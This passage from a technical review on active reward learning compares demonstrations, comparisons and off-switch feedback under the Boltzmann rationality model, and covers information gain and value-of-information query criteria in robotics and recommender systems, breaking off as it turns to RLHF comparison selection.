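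They also tested the combination on 15 people with a physical Fetch robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants preferred the robot's performance when comparisons were included (p < 0.05) but did not find it significantly easier to train that way. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. When trained on demonstrations alone, the robot often made no attempt to reach the goal because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

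### A small model in which either format can win

Ghosal and colleagues built a toy model to show how a person's reliability can change whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative. The person cares about exactly one of N things, called directions, and wants either more of it or less. This gives 2N possible reward functions, all equally likely at first. Each direction has one extreme option at each end and K conservative options on each side.

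With N = 2 and K = 4, the options could be a menu for a diner who cares about either spice or salt. There is one very spicy dish and one with no spice at all, along with four fairly spicy dishes and four fairly mild ones. Ten similar dishes differ in salt. The rewards are as follows, with R1 > R2 > R3 > 0:

- An extreme option is worth R1 if it suits the person's taste and −R1 if it is the opposite of what they want.
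- A conservative option is worth R2 if it suits them and −R2 if it doesn't.
- Every option in a direction the person doesn't care about is worth R3.

A demonstration is a choice from all 2N(K + 1) options (20 dishes in the example). A comparison is a choice between only the two extreme options in one direction.

If the comparison is about the direction the person cares about, the options differ in reward by 2 · R1. The person then picks the one that suits them with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βR1)). If it is about another direction, both options are worth R3 and the person picks at random. The learner considers the two answers equally likely, so its uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Let h(p) be the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. If the learner knew the reward function, the remaining uncertainty would be h(p) with probability 1/N and one bit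 otherwise. The answer form therefore gives

EIG(comparison) = (1 − h(p)) / N.

The belief form is easier for the demonstration. After an extreme choice, the learner's belief in each reward function is proportional to exp(β × the option's reward under that function). The 2N weights are exp(βR1), exp(−βR1) and 2(N − 1) copies of exp(βR3). Let E be their sum and H_E the entropy of the updated belief. Replacing R1 with R2 gives the corresponding values F and H_F for a conservative choice. Since there are K times as many conservative options, the person makes an extreme choice with probability E / (E + K·F), and

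EIG(demonstration) = log₂(2N) − (E·H_E + K·F·H_F) / (E + K·F).

If there is only one direction and K is above 0, the comparison yields more information than the demonstration at every finite positive β. The person is equally likely to choose an extreme option under either reward function, so only the side they choose is informative. An extreme choice gives as much information as the comparison, but a conservative one gives less because the two conservative options are closer in reward, which makes mistakes more common. With K = 4, R1 = 2, R2 = 1 and β = 1, the demonstration yields 0.62 bits and the comparison 0.87. The two formats yield the same amount only at β = 0, where both yield nothing, and in the limit of no mistakes, where both yield one bit.

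When the diner could care about any one of N directions, a comparison may test the wrong one. If the learner asks about spice, there is a 1/N chance that the diner cares about spice, and otherwise the answer is random. A demonstration avoids this problem because the diner can choose any dish on the menu. If they choose reliably, their dish reveals both what they care about and whether they want more or less of it.

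The table gives the gains for N = 2, K = 4, R1 = 2, R2 = 1 and R3 = 0.5. The learner starts with two bits of uncertainty.

| β | Chance that a demonstration is an extreme option | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from comparing the extremes of one direction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.60 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.5, slightly more than half of the diner's choices come from the half of the menu they don't care about, so the demonstration gives almost no information about the direction. Most of their choices are also conservative. At β = 3, 92% of their choices come from the half they care about, and they usually choose the best dish on the menu. The demonstration becomes more informative than the comparison when β reaches about 1.1.

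The same β produces very different error rates in the two formats. At β = 1, the diner picks the better of two extreme dishes 98% of the time when the question is about the right direction, but picks the best of all 20 dishes only 20% of the time, because so many others are nearly as good. Increasing the number of directions makes the comparison less likely to be about the right one. With ten directions and β = 1, the formats provide almost the same amount of information, 0.087 bits for the comparison and 0.089 for the demonstration.

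### A better pair and a more cautious rule

Ghosal and colleagues considered only comparisons within one direction, and pointed out that the best comparison overall must yield at least as much information. A pair that covers both directions can yield considerably more. If the learner offers the very spicy dish and the very salty one, their rewards differ by 1.5 or 2.5 under every reward function, so no diner is indifferent between them. Choosing the spicy dish is evidence that the diner either likes spice or dislikes salt.

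At β = 0.5 this pair yields 0.16 bits, less than the 0.24 from comparing the extremes of one direction. It yields slightly more than the extremes at β = 1 (0.46 bits) and nearly twice as much at β = 3 (0.95 bits). The demonstration still yields more than this pair when people are reliable, but only above a β of about 1.5 instead of 1.1. Part of the disadvantage of comparisons in the toy model therefore comes from the pairs it includes.

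A learner could also prefer comparisons because their results vary less. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the gain from a piece of feedback as how much it reduces the learner's worst possible error. It recommends asking for the feedback with the largest worst-case gain across the person's possible responses.

In the toy model, such a rule can change the decision even if we measure the remaining uncertainty by entropy instead of error. At β = 1.5, the demonstration and the comparison between the spicy and salty dishes both leave 1.31 bits of uncertainty on average. The comparison leaves that amount whichever dish the diner picks. The demonstration leaves 0.86 bits after an extreme choice but 1.62 after a conservative one, and the conservative choice is more likely. A learner that maximises expected information gain would have almost no reason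 to prefer either format, but one that minimises worst-case uncertainty would choose the comparison.

### Choosing the kind of feedback in a gridworld

The same reversal occurs in a more realistic simulation. Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid in which each square has one of four colours and each colour has an unknown reward. The learner could request three kinds of feedback:

- For a demonstration, it picked the starting square.
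- For a comparison, it picked two trajectories.
- For the off switch, it picked a trajectory for the person to halt at a time of their choosing.

Movement in the grid was slightly random, so the person couldn't choose a whole path in advance. The researchers therefore modelled a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each move, in which the person was more likely to choose moves with better long-term prospects.

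For each kind of feedback, they found the query with the highest expected information gain, using the same β for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low. As in the toy model, this is because a comparison leaves out options that would dilute the information.

This result contradicts the advice to always start with demonstrations but is consistent with the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues. If a person will provide a demonstration anyway, the robot loses nothing by waiting for it before choosing a question. If the robot can ask for only one piece of feedback and the person is unreliable, it may learn more from a comparison. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations best at first because their simulated people never erred, which corresponds to an infinite β.

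The robot can apply the information-gain criterion to other kinds of feedback only if it has a suitable model of each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes choice sets and groundings for six kinds, including ratings. A rating is a choice from a range of numbers, all of which ground to the trajectory being rated. Under the Boltzmann formula alone, every rating would be equally likely, so the expected gain would be zero. The robot needs an additional rule to connect the number to the reward.

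### The two uses of β

An active learner uses β both to decide what to ask for and to interpret the response. Ghosal and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses by giving simulated learners the correct β for both, only one, or neither.

In the first experiment, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for the off switch. A learner with the wrong β assumed 1 for all three. Using the correct β to choose the query was particularly important, because demonstrations were nearly random and comparisons were almost free of mistakes. Interpreting the answers with the wrong β did less harm, because the learner only gave comparisons too little weight.

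In the second experiment, the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for the off switch, but the learner assumed 10 for all of them. It still chose mostly demonstrations, which were usually a good choice of query, but its inference suffered because it interpreted them as if they contained hardly any mistakes. When comparisons were the most reliable format and the learner again overestimated every β, it needed the correct values both to choose comparisons and to avoid giving the answers too much weight.

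### Why overestimating β does more harm

In the simulations with a single kind of feedback, learners that assumed β = 1 did much worse than learners with the correct value when people were less reliable than β = 1 implies. When people were more reliable, the assumption made little difference to regret, the reward a robot loses by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. With demonstrations from simulated people who cared too little about the future, learners that assumed β = 0.5 did nearly as well as those with a fitted β, and learners that assumed β = 5 did worse than those that assumed β = 1.

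The table quantifies the asymmetry for the original two-hypothesis example, in which either A is worth +1 and B −1, or the reverse. It gives the average change, after one answer, in the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. A positive number means that the answer helped on average.

| True β | Assumed β | Average change (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.16 |
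| 0.5 | 3 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.54 |

A person with β = 0.5 picks the worse option 27% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 3, a single mistake makes it assign 99.8% probability to the wrong reward function, which leaves it worse off than if it had not asked. If the person has β = 3 and the learner assumes β = 0.5, the learner updates too little on answers that are nearly always right, but it still gets more than half of the available information and can make up the rest by asking more questions.

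Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β · d), where β is the assumed rationality parameter and d is the reward lost by the mistake. This bound falls exponentially as the assumed β increases, so overestimating β can damage reward inference when people make mistakes.

Their argument that low values of β are safe is weaker. They state that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This isn't true in general, because another reward function may favour the chosen option by a larger margin and so make the choice more probable. If A beats B by 1 under the true function and by 2 under another, a choice of A is more probable under the second function at any finite positive β. Low values were also only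 partly safe in the simulations, where underestimating β barely affected regret but increased the error in the estimated rewards. Regret can stay low despite this error because inaccurate rewards can still lead to the same plan as the true ones.

### Measuring reliability before learning

Researchers usually leave β at 1 or set it by hand. Bıyık and colleagues used 1 for comparisons and 0.02 for demonstrations, but raised the value for demonstrations to 0.2 when they used the best available trajectory as the demonstration. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β from calibration tasks. They told a simulated person which reward function to pursue, observed the feedback, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. Four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. Learners that used the estimated value did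 almost as well as those given the true value.

People may also make systematic mistakes that don't follow the Boltzmann model. To test this, the researchers simulated three biases in demonstrations:

- Myopia means giving too little weight to later rewards.
- An extremal bias means paying attention mainly to the most intense moments.
- Optimism means overestimating the chance of good outcomes (and pessimism the chance of bad ones).

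A fitted β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. When simulated people were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the fitted β and the exact model is uncertain.

Fitting β can fail because a value measured on one task doesn't apply to another. The fitted β was about the same for myopic people whichever reward function they pursued, but it varied more for optimistic people. Fitting can also fail because, at some levels of optimism or myopia, all the candidate reward functions explained the biased behaviour about equally well, so no value of β could have identified the right one.

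Biases can affect one feedback format more than another. Someone with wrong beliefs about how the robot moves will plan a poor demonstration, but those beliefs don't matter when the person compares two trajectories the robot has already completed. A learner that models such a bias could request comparisons for that reason alone.

### The seven-person study

Ghosal and colleagues then tested fitted values of β on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in the coloured grid. To learn each reward function, the researchers used a β fitted to that person's feedback on the other four, which gave 35 trials in all.

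| Feedback used | Effect of fitting β instead of assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | Better | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so measuring their reliability could add little. The benefit was especially large for active selection, where a learner with β = 1 for everything could not account for the comparisons' greater reliability.

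The study was designed to create this difference in reliability. For demonstrations, participants steered with arrow keys while the program advanced six steps a second, and if they didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in the same direction. For comparisons, they could take as long as they liked and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. The results support measuring reliability separately for each format, but they don't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating than at comparing.

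Participants also gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so their additional experience with the grid could explain part of the difference in reliability, although everyone had unlimited practice beforehand. The interface displayed the reward function throughout, and the participants' task was to follow it, so their mistakes came from calculating and steering rather than from uncertainty about what they wanted. Because the true reward function was known, the learned rewards could be checked against it, but people pursuing their own preferences might be reliable in different ways. Calibration would also be harder, because a designer would have to persuade them to pursue someone else's goals temporarily.

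### Error-free teaching

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the older finding for people who don't make mistakes. It measures how much of the space of reward weights remains possible after feedback from an error-free teacher. Demonstrations left the smallest region after five randomly chosen pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, but comparisons left the smallest region when feedback of one kind was unlimited.

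They also proved that, in general, unlimited comparisons can reveal the teacher's whole ranking of trajectories, while unlimited demonstrations reveal only what is best from each starting point. These results assume a teacher who never errs, so they don't show whether comparisons are better at low β.

Choosing the feedback well could matter more than its format. In a second environment with lava, random comparisons taught the learner less than random uses of the off switch. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, while a teacher tended to halt the robot just before it went in. Larian and colleagues then used an algorithm that first picked environments that could reveal different things about the reward, and then picked the feedback within them. For every type of feedback, it reduced regret in new environments to zero in the gridworld and close to zero in the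 lava environment. The algorithm knew the true reward function because its job was to teach, whereas a learner would have to select informative environments and questions without knowing it.

The environments matter because no kind of feedback can show how much a person values a feature that is the same in every available trajectory. A demonstration in an environment where the feature varies might show this immediately.

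### When a demonstration is reliable about only some features

A single β for each format can still be too simple, because people don't pay equal attention to everything while demonstrating. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about a person sitting nearby. A learner that treats the whole demonstration as equally careful will infer that the distance to the person hardly matters.

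In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with demonstrations and use comparisons to fill the gaps they leave. Their method is given a diagnosis of which features the learner learned well from the demonstrations, which the demonstrations neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps the learner's belief about the well-learned features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones and pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then selects the comparisons with the highest expected information gain, which are about the neglected features because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

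In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected belief improved performance by 13% after five comparisons and 11% after ten, relative to standard active learning from the same demonstrations. The largest improvement was 31%, after four comparisons in one configuration. The standard learner had to use some of its early questions to undo false conclusions from the demonstrations. These experiments don't show whether skipping the demonstrations would have been better, because they include no learner that did so.

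Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people. Half of the questions each person answered came with an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. After ten comparisons, the corrected belief and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The test favoured the method because the researchers told the learner which feature was neglected and generated the initial demonstrations themselves instead of collecting them from participants.

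Directing people's attention for too long can reduce performance. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers revealed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

In the same study, Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of 12 other people who had physically guided a robot arm to correct it, also with explanations. Average physical demand was significantly lower for comparisons (3.8) than for demonstrations (31.7). Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant, and the scores were almost the same when physical demand was excluded (20.1 and 22.7). Participants who made comparisons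 didn't have to move the arm, but the groups were too small to establish whether comparisons also required less thought.

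## Learning the reward function or learning what to do

A robot rarely needs to know the whole reward function, because it only has to choose good actions. A question can therefore yield a lot of information without changing the robot's behaviour. Several criteria for choosing questions avoid this because they are based on how the answer would affect what the robot does.

### A question whose answer changes nothing

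Suppose a delivery robot can take a canal path, a main road or a shopping arcade. The person prefers either the canal or the road, and the learner considers both equally likely. The preferred route is worth +0.5 and the other −0.5. The arcade plays music, which is worth +2 if the person likes it and −2 if they don't, again with equal probability. But the arcade is also slow, which subtracts 5 points. Its total is −3 or −7, so the robot should avoid it either way.

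The learner can ask one of two questions, and the person answers with β = 1. It can show the person two clips of the robot that differ only in whether music is playing. The clips' rewards differ by 2, as in the original two-hypothesis example, so the expected information gain is again 0.47 bits. Alternatively, it can ask the person to choose between the canal and the road. The routes' rewards differ by 1, so the person picks the better route 73% of the time and the expected information gain is 0.16 bits.

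A learner that maximises information gain asks about music, but the answer doesn't help the robot choose between the canal and the road. Even a second music question would gain more than 0.16 bits, so the learner would ask about music twice before asking anything that could help with that choice.

### Expected value of information

The expected value of information (EVOI) is how much better the final decision is expected to be because of the answer. For a query with possible answers y and a robot with possible actions a,

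EVOI = Σ p(y) · max E[r(a) | y] − max E[r(a)],

where each maximum is over actions. The first term is the reward the robot can expect if it hears the answer and then takes the action that looks best. The second is what it can expect if it acts now.

Before any question, the canal and the road each have an expected reward of 0. After the person names a route, the probability that they prefer it is 0.73, so its expected reward is 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23. The question "canal or road?" therefore has an EVOI of 0.23. The music question has an EVOI of 0, because no answer to it makes the arcade the best route.

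EVOI is in units of reward, so a designer who can say how much reward a minute of the person's time is worth can compare the value of a question directly with the time it takes. EVOI is never negative, since the robot can always ignore the answer. But it can be zero for a question that would be useful if followed by others. In the two-hypothesis example, a learner that is 90% sure A is better would still choose A after one answer of B, so the EVOI of "A or B?" is zero, although its expected information gain is positive. Two answers of B would lower the learner's confidence in A to 14% and reverse the decision, so asking twice has an EVOI of 0.13.

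This shortsightedness also appeared in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which used comparisons between films to learn what simulated users wanted. Average regret started at just under 0.3. An exhaustive search for the pair with the highest EVOI reduced regret most over the first two questions, but took six questions to bring it down to 0.03. It took five with a simple heuristic that drew two reward functions at random from the current belief and asked the user to choose between the film with the highest reward under each.

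A robot that learns while it works can use EVOI to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a simulated car on a crowded motorway that could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At each step, the car computed the EVOI of asking the person to choose between two of these actions, and it asked only if the best question's EVOI exceeded a threshold. It scored significantly higher than both a car that asked at random times and one that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action, while asking fewer questions on average.

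Myers and colleagues describe a robot that averages over reward functions and then picks an action, but their printed formula takes the maximum separately for each reward function and then averages. Calculated exactly, the formula gives every question a value of zero, because averaging over the possible answers returns the learner's original expectation.

### The best recommendations are also the best question

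A shop that shows a customer several products might want to sell one or to find out what the customer likes. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) prove that if people never err and only the next question is considered, the best set of k recommendations is also the choice query of size k with the highest expected value of information (EVOI). They first published this result in 2010. It means that the two aims don't conflict under these conditions, even though the products most likely to please may not seem the most revealing to compare.

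The proof compares two values of a set. Its value as recommendations is the expected reward of the option the person would pick from it and keep. Its value as a question is the expected reward of the best single option the system could recommend after hearing the pick, which is the EVOI plus a constant. The argument has three steps:

1. Every set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as recommendations. Once the person has picked an option, the system can recommend either that option or something better.
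2. Take any question and replace each option with what the system would recommend if the person picked it. The new set is worth at least as much as recommendations as the old set was as a question, because each person can take the replacement they would have been given, or another option they like more.
3. The best set of recommendations is worth at least as much as the new set, and therefore at least as much as any question. By step 1, it is worth at least that much as a question too.

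One of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has five items, each scored on two features: A (0.35, 0.68), B (0.90, 0.20), C (0, 0.75), D (1, 0) and E (0.50, 0.30). The person gives weight w to the first feature and 1 − w to the second, and every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best single recommendation is B, with an expected reward of 0.55. The table gives the values of four of the ten possible pairs.

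| Pair | Value as recommendations, no mistakes | EVOI, no mistakes | EVOI at β = 10 | EVOI at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.010 |
| A and B | 0.662 | 0.123 | 0.103 | 0.005 |
| C and E | 0.507 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| C and D | 0.661 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.020 |

When people make no mistakes, A and D are the best pair both to recommend and to ask about. B is the best item to recommend alone, but it is not in the pair because it is a compromise, and A and D can serve each kind of person separately.

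### Options nobody would want

C and E are a poor pair to recommend. E is nobody's favourite, since for every value of w either A or D beats it, and C is the favourite of only one person in six. Giving everyone B would be better than letting them choose between C and E. But asking people to choose between C and E is almost as good a question as the best one. The people who pick C over E are nearly the same people who would pick A over D, so the system can ask about C and E and then recommend A or D.

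Unwanted options can therefore be informative, but the theorem shows that a designer never needs them if people don't err. If the designer replaces C and E with what the system would recommend after each answer, the new options are A and D, and the choice between them reveals at least as much information relevant to the decision. The same argument applies to hypothetical items. Some behavioural scientists criticise questions about them, and Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the best one-step question can always consist of available items.

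### What survives when people make mistakes

The equivalence still holds if each option other than the person's favourite has the same small probability of being picked by mistake, but only for sets of *at most* k options. The replacements in step 2 may include duplicates, which leave a smaller set. Adding arbitrary items to bring the set back to k options wouldn't lower its value if people never made mistakes, but it can when they sometimes pick a bad added item by mistake.

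Under the Boltzmann model (the "logit" model in this literature), the best recommendations are only close to the best question. If two options differ in reward by z, the expected loss from mistakes is z times the chance of picking the worse one:

z / (1 + exp(βz)).

This is small when z is small, because the mistake loses little value, and also when z is large, because the mistake is rare. Its maximum is 0.279/β for two options and W((k − 1)/e)/β for k options, where W is the inverse of the function x · exp(x). Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best recommendation set falls short of the best question's value by no more than this maximum.

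At β = 10 the bound for pairs is 0.028, and A and D are still the best pair both to recommend and to ask about, although asking about C and D is equally good. At β = 1 the bound is 0.28, which is too loose to be useful because it is more than twice the value of the best question when people make no mistakes. The equivalence fails at this β, since the best pair to recommend is A and B, with an EVOI of only 0.005, while asking about C and D has four times that EVOI. All the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so people with β = 1 choose almost at random, but they are a little more reliable about C and D because these two items differ most.

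### Building the set one option at a time

The theorem also makes good questions easier to compute. Calculating the EVOI of a set requires finding the best recommendation after every possible answer, but calculating the set's value as recommendations involves only the options in it. For people who never err, that value has diminishing returns, because an added option helps only those who prefer it to everything already in the set, and fewer people do as the set grows.

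A greedy algorithm that keeps adding the most valuable option therefore reaches at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best value. This is 75% for pairs and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63%, for large sets. By the theorem, the guarantee also applies to questions. It avoids the difficulty with sequences discussed earlier because it concerns the options within one question. With the constant rate of mistakes, adding an option can lower the value, and a randomised version of the algorithm guarantees only 1/e, or 37%. Boltzmann choices don't have diminishing returns, so Viappiani and Boutilier run the algorithm as if people never erred, then reduce its guarantee by the bound on the loss due to mistakes.

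These percentages refer to the total expected reward, not to the improvement that the question brings, so they guarantee less than they seem to. In the five-item example, 75% of the best value is 0.51, but the system can expect 0.55 by recommending B without asking anything. The result also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which can't be inferred from choices. In practice, the algorithm does much better than the guarantee. In this example, it picks B and then A, a pair with an EVOI of 0.123, when the maximum is 0.124.

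Viappiani and Boutilier also tested the algorithm on a database of 187 rental homes. Finding the best set of three took 98 seconds by exhaustive search and 0.07 seconds with the greedy algorithm. When simulated users chose between pairs without error, the greedy algorithm found the user's favourite home after roughly 10 to 15 questions, almost as few as exhaustive search needed. On a second housing dataset with noisier answers, it sometimes settled on a home that wasn't the user's favourite.

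### Asking about the difference between two plans

A robot chooses a policy, a rule that determines its action in every situation, rather than a product from a list as a shop does. There are usually far too many policies to compute the EVOI of every question exactly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show why learning the weights can be wasteful in this setting. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the Driver simulation and found the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to nearly the same driving. Their learner shows the person two paths, each optimal for weights that are still plausible, and picks the pair for which following the wrong path instead of the right one would be worst.

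*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) also uses information gain, but measures information about which plan is best rather than about the whole reward function. In the paper's example, a robot has four moves to collect food and can ask a person to rate each of four foods. Only two plans could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

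Their method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its belief and computes a good policy for each.
2. It finds the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

The expected total reward of a policy is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it. If π₁ and π₂ visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their expected total rewards, as the cherry's does. IDRL targets this difference rather than just which policy is best, so it puts little effort into choosing between two policies that are almost equally good. It also avoids the problem with one-step EVOI, because an answer can give information about the difference even when it isn't enough to reverse the decision.

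Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL only with simulated answers. In two tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and an expert rated short clips of its movement. The table gives the estimated regret after 20 ratings, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the learner chose clips | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
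| Expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain information gain was no better than random selection here. Its questions covered the whole corridor, while IDRL's began with clips near the starting position and moved further along as the policy improved. IDRL's advantage over information gain was much smaller elsewhere, and was only slight in Driver. In eight standard robot-movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL was better on average but did worse than random selection in a few, including HalfCheetah, a running task. Its corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the other methods, because it had to keep computing new candidate policies.

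### Treating reward functions as equivalent

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), let the designer define which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when the weights w and w′ lead to similar behaviour. The learner then picks the query Q that maximises

Σ p(q) · E[f(w, w′) | q],

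where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are two independent draws from the belief after that answer. If every reward function that remains plausible leads to the same behaviour, further questions add nothing, even if the weights themselves are still uncertain. Plain information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to w.

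Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f:

- The likelihood version measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons.
- The EPIC version uses an existing distance between reward functions that ignores changes which can't affect the best policy.
- The ranking version measures whether two reward functions give a set of trajectories similar choice probabilities under the Boltzmann model.

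All three of their experiments tested transfer. The learner queried simulated people in one setting, and the researchers then measured in another setting how well the learned reward matched the true one. The simulated people answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, trajectories had 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the researchers applied the learned reward to a different model of arm. In the third, the learner compared comments from a forum for veterinary questions, and the researchers tested its estimate of writing quality on a philosophy forum. Every version of f they tried beat plain information gain in every experiment, by up to 85%.

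Matching f to the measure of success did not always help. On the forums, the likelihood version eventually did better than the ranking version even on the ranking measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the learner looks only one question ahead.

These experiments show that choosing questions for the new setting helps, but the learner had to know that setting. The designer computes f on comparisons or trajectories typical of the place where the robot will work, and the plain information gain method was not given these. The results therefore provide little evidence about a robot whose later tasks are unknown.

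### When the later tasks are unknown

The strongest reason to learn the whole reward function is that tasks change. Suppose a new entrance cuts the arcade's delay from 5 points to 1. The arcade is now worth +1 to someone who likes music and −3 to someone who doesn't, so the answer to the music question can change the robot's route.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | EVOI with the slow arcade | EVOI with the faster arcade |
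|---|---|---|---|
| Music or no music? | 0.47 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Canal or road? | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A learner that chose its questions by EVOI for the original task would know nothing about music when the entrance opened. It could instead average the EVOI over the tasks it might face. If the entrance has an even chance of opening, the music question is worth 0.13 on average, less than the 0.23 from asking about the routes. The music question is better only if the chance is above 88%. Uncertainty about later tasks therefore does not by itself justify using plain information gain, as long as a designer can list the likely tasks and give them rough probabilities.

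Information gain is a sensible default when nobody can write such a list. By Bernardo's argument, it equals the EVOI when the decision is which belief to report and the report is scored logarithmically. This fits a learner that produces a reward estimate for others to put to uses that aren't known in advance. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for demonstrations. One of its criteria favors information about how much reward the robot's current policy loses in each state, and a separate one applies when the goal is to learn the reward function.

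Decision-focused questions can leave parts of the reward function poorly estimated. The appendix to *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* reports that in small test environments, IDRL's reward estimates were usually less accurate over the whole environment than those of the other methods, although its policies were better. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and propose a version that considers many environments at once.

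Accurate weights do not guarantee good behaviour in a new task either. Wilde and colleagues found that the quality of the learned path predicted the robot's performance in new scenarios better than the error in the weights did. An experiment to settle this would have learners choose their questions without knowing the later tasks, and then compare their behaviour on those tasks. Lindner and colleagues instead evaluated each policy in the environment where the robot had learned, and Ellis and colleagues gave their method examples from the new environment.

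## Choosing which responses to compare when training language models

Training a language model from human feedback can take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so choosing them well could save annotators a lot of time. The methods from robotics carry over, but expected information gain is much harder to estimate when the reward model is a large neural network. A new complication is that the most informative pair for the reward model can be a poor example for training the language model.

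### What there is to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator labels one of them as better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

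Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of responses from many models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label alone doesn't show whether this was because of the correct name, the advice to check or the greater length.

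A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. If the new layer is linear, the reward of response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y),

where φ is the embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes from the text, and η is a list of weights. This is the same weighted sum that roboticists use. But the Driver simulation had four features, all chosen by a designer, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters supplies 4,096 that nobody chose. Training adjusts η, and often the rest of the network, to make the labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

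Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels. It treats

λ · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as the reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the response, and λ is a constant. In effect, the language model learns to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

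Someone has to decide which prompts to use, how to generate candidate responses, which two to compare and who should label them. In their review, Liu and colleagues divide methods for choosing comparisons into two groups. Some plan a whole batch using a criterion such as D-optimality. Others pick comparisons as they go, using the variance of the predicted reward difference, the entropy of the label or its expected information gain. They note that optimal designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

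### Why two samples are often too alike

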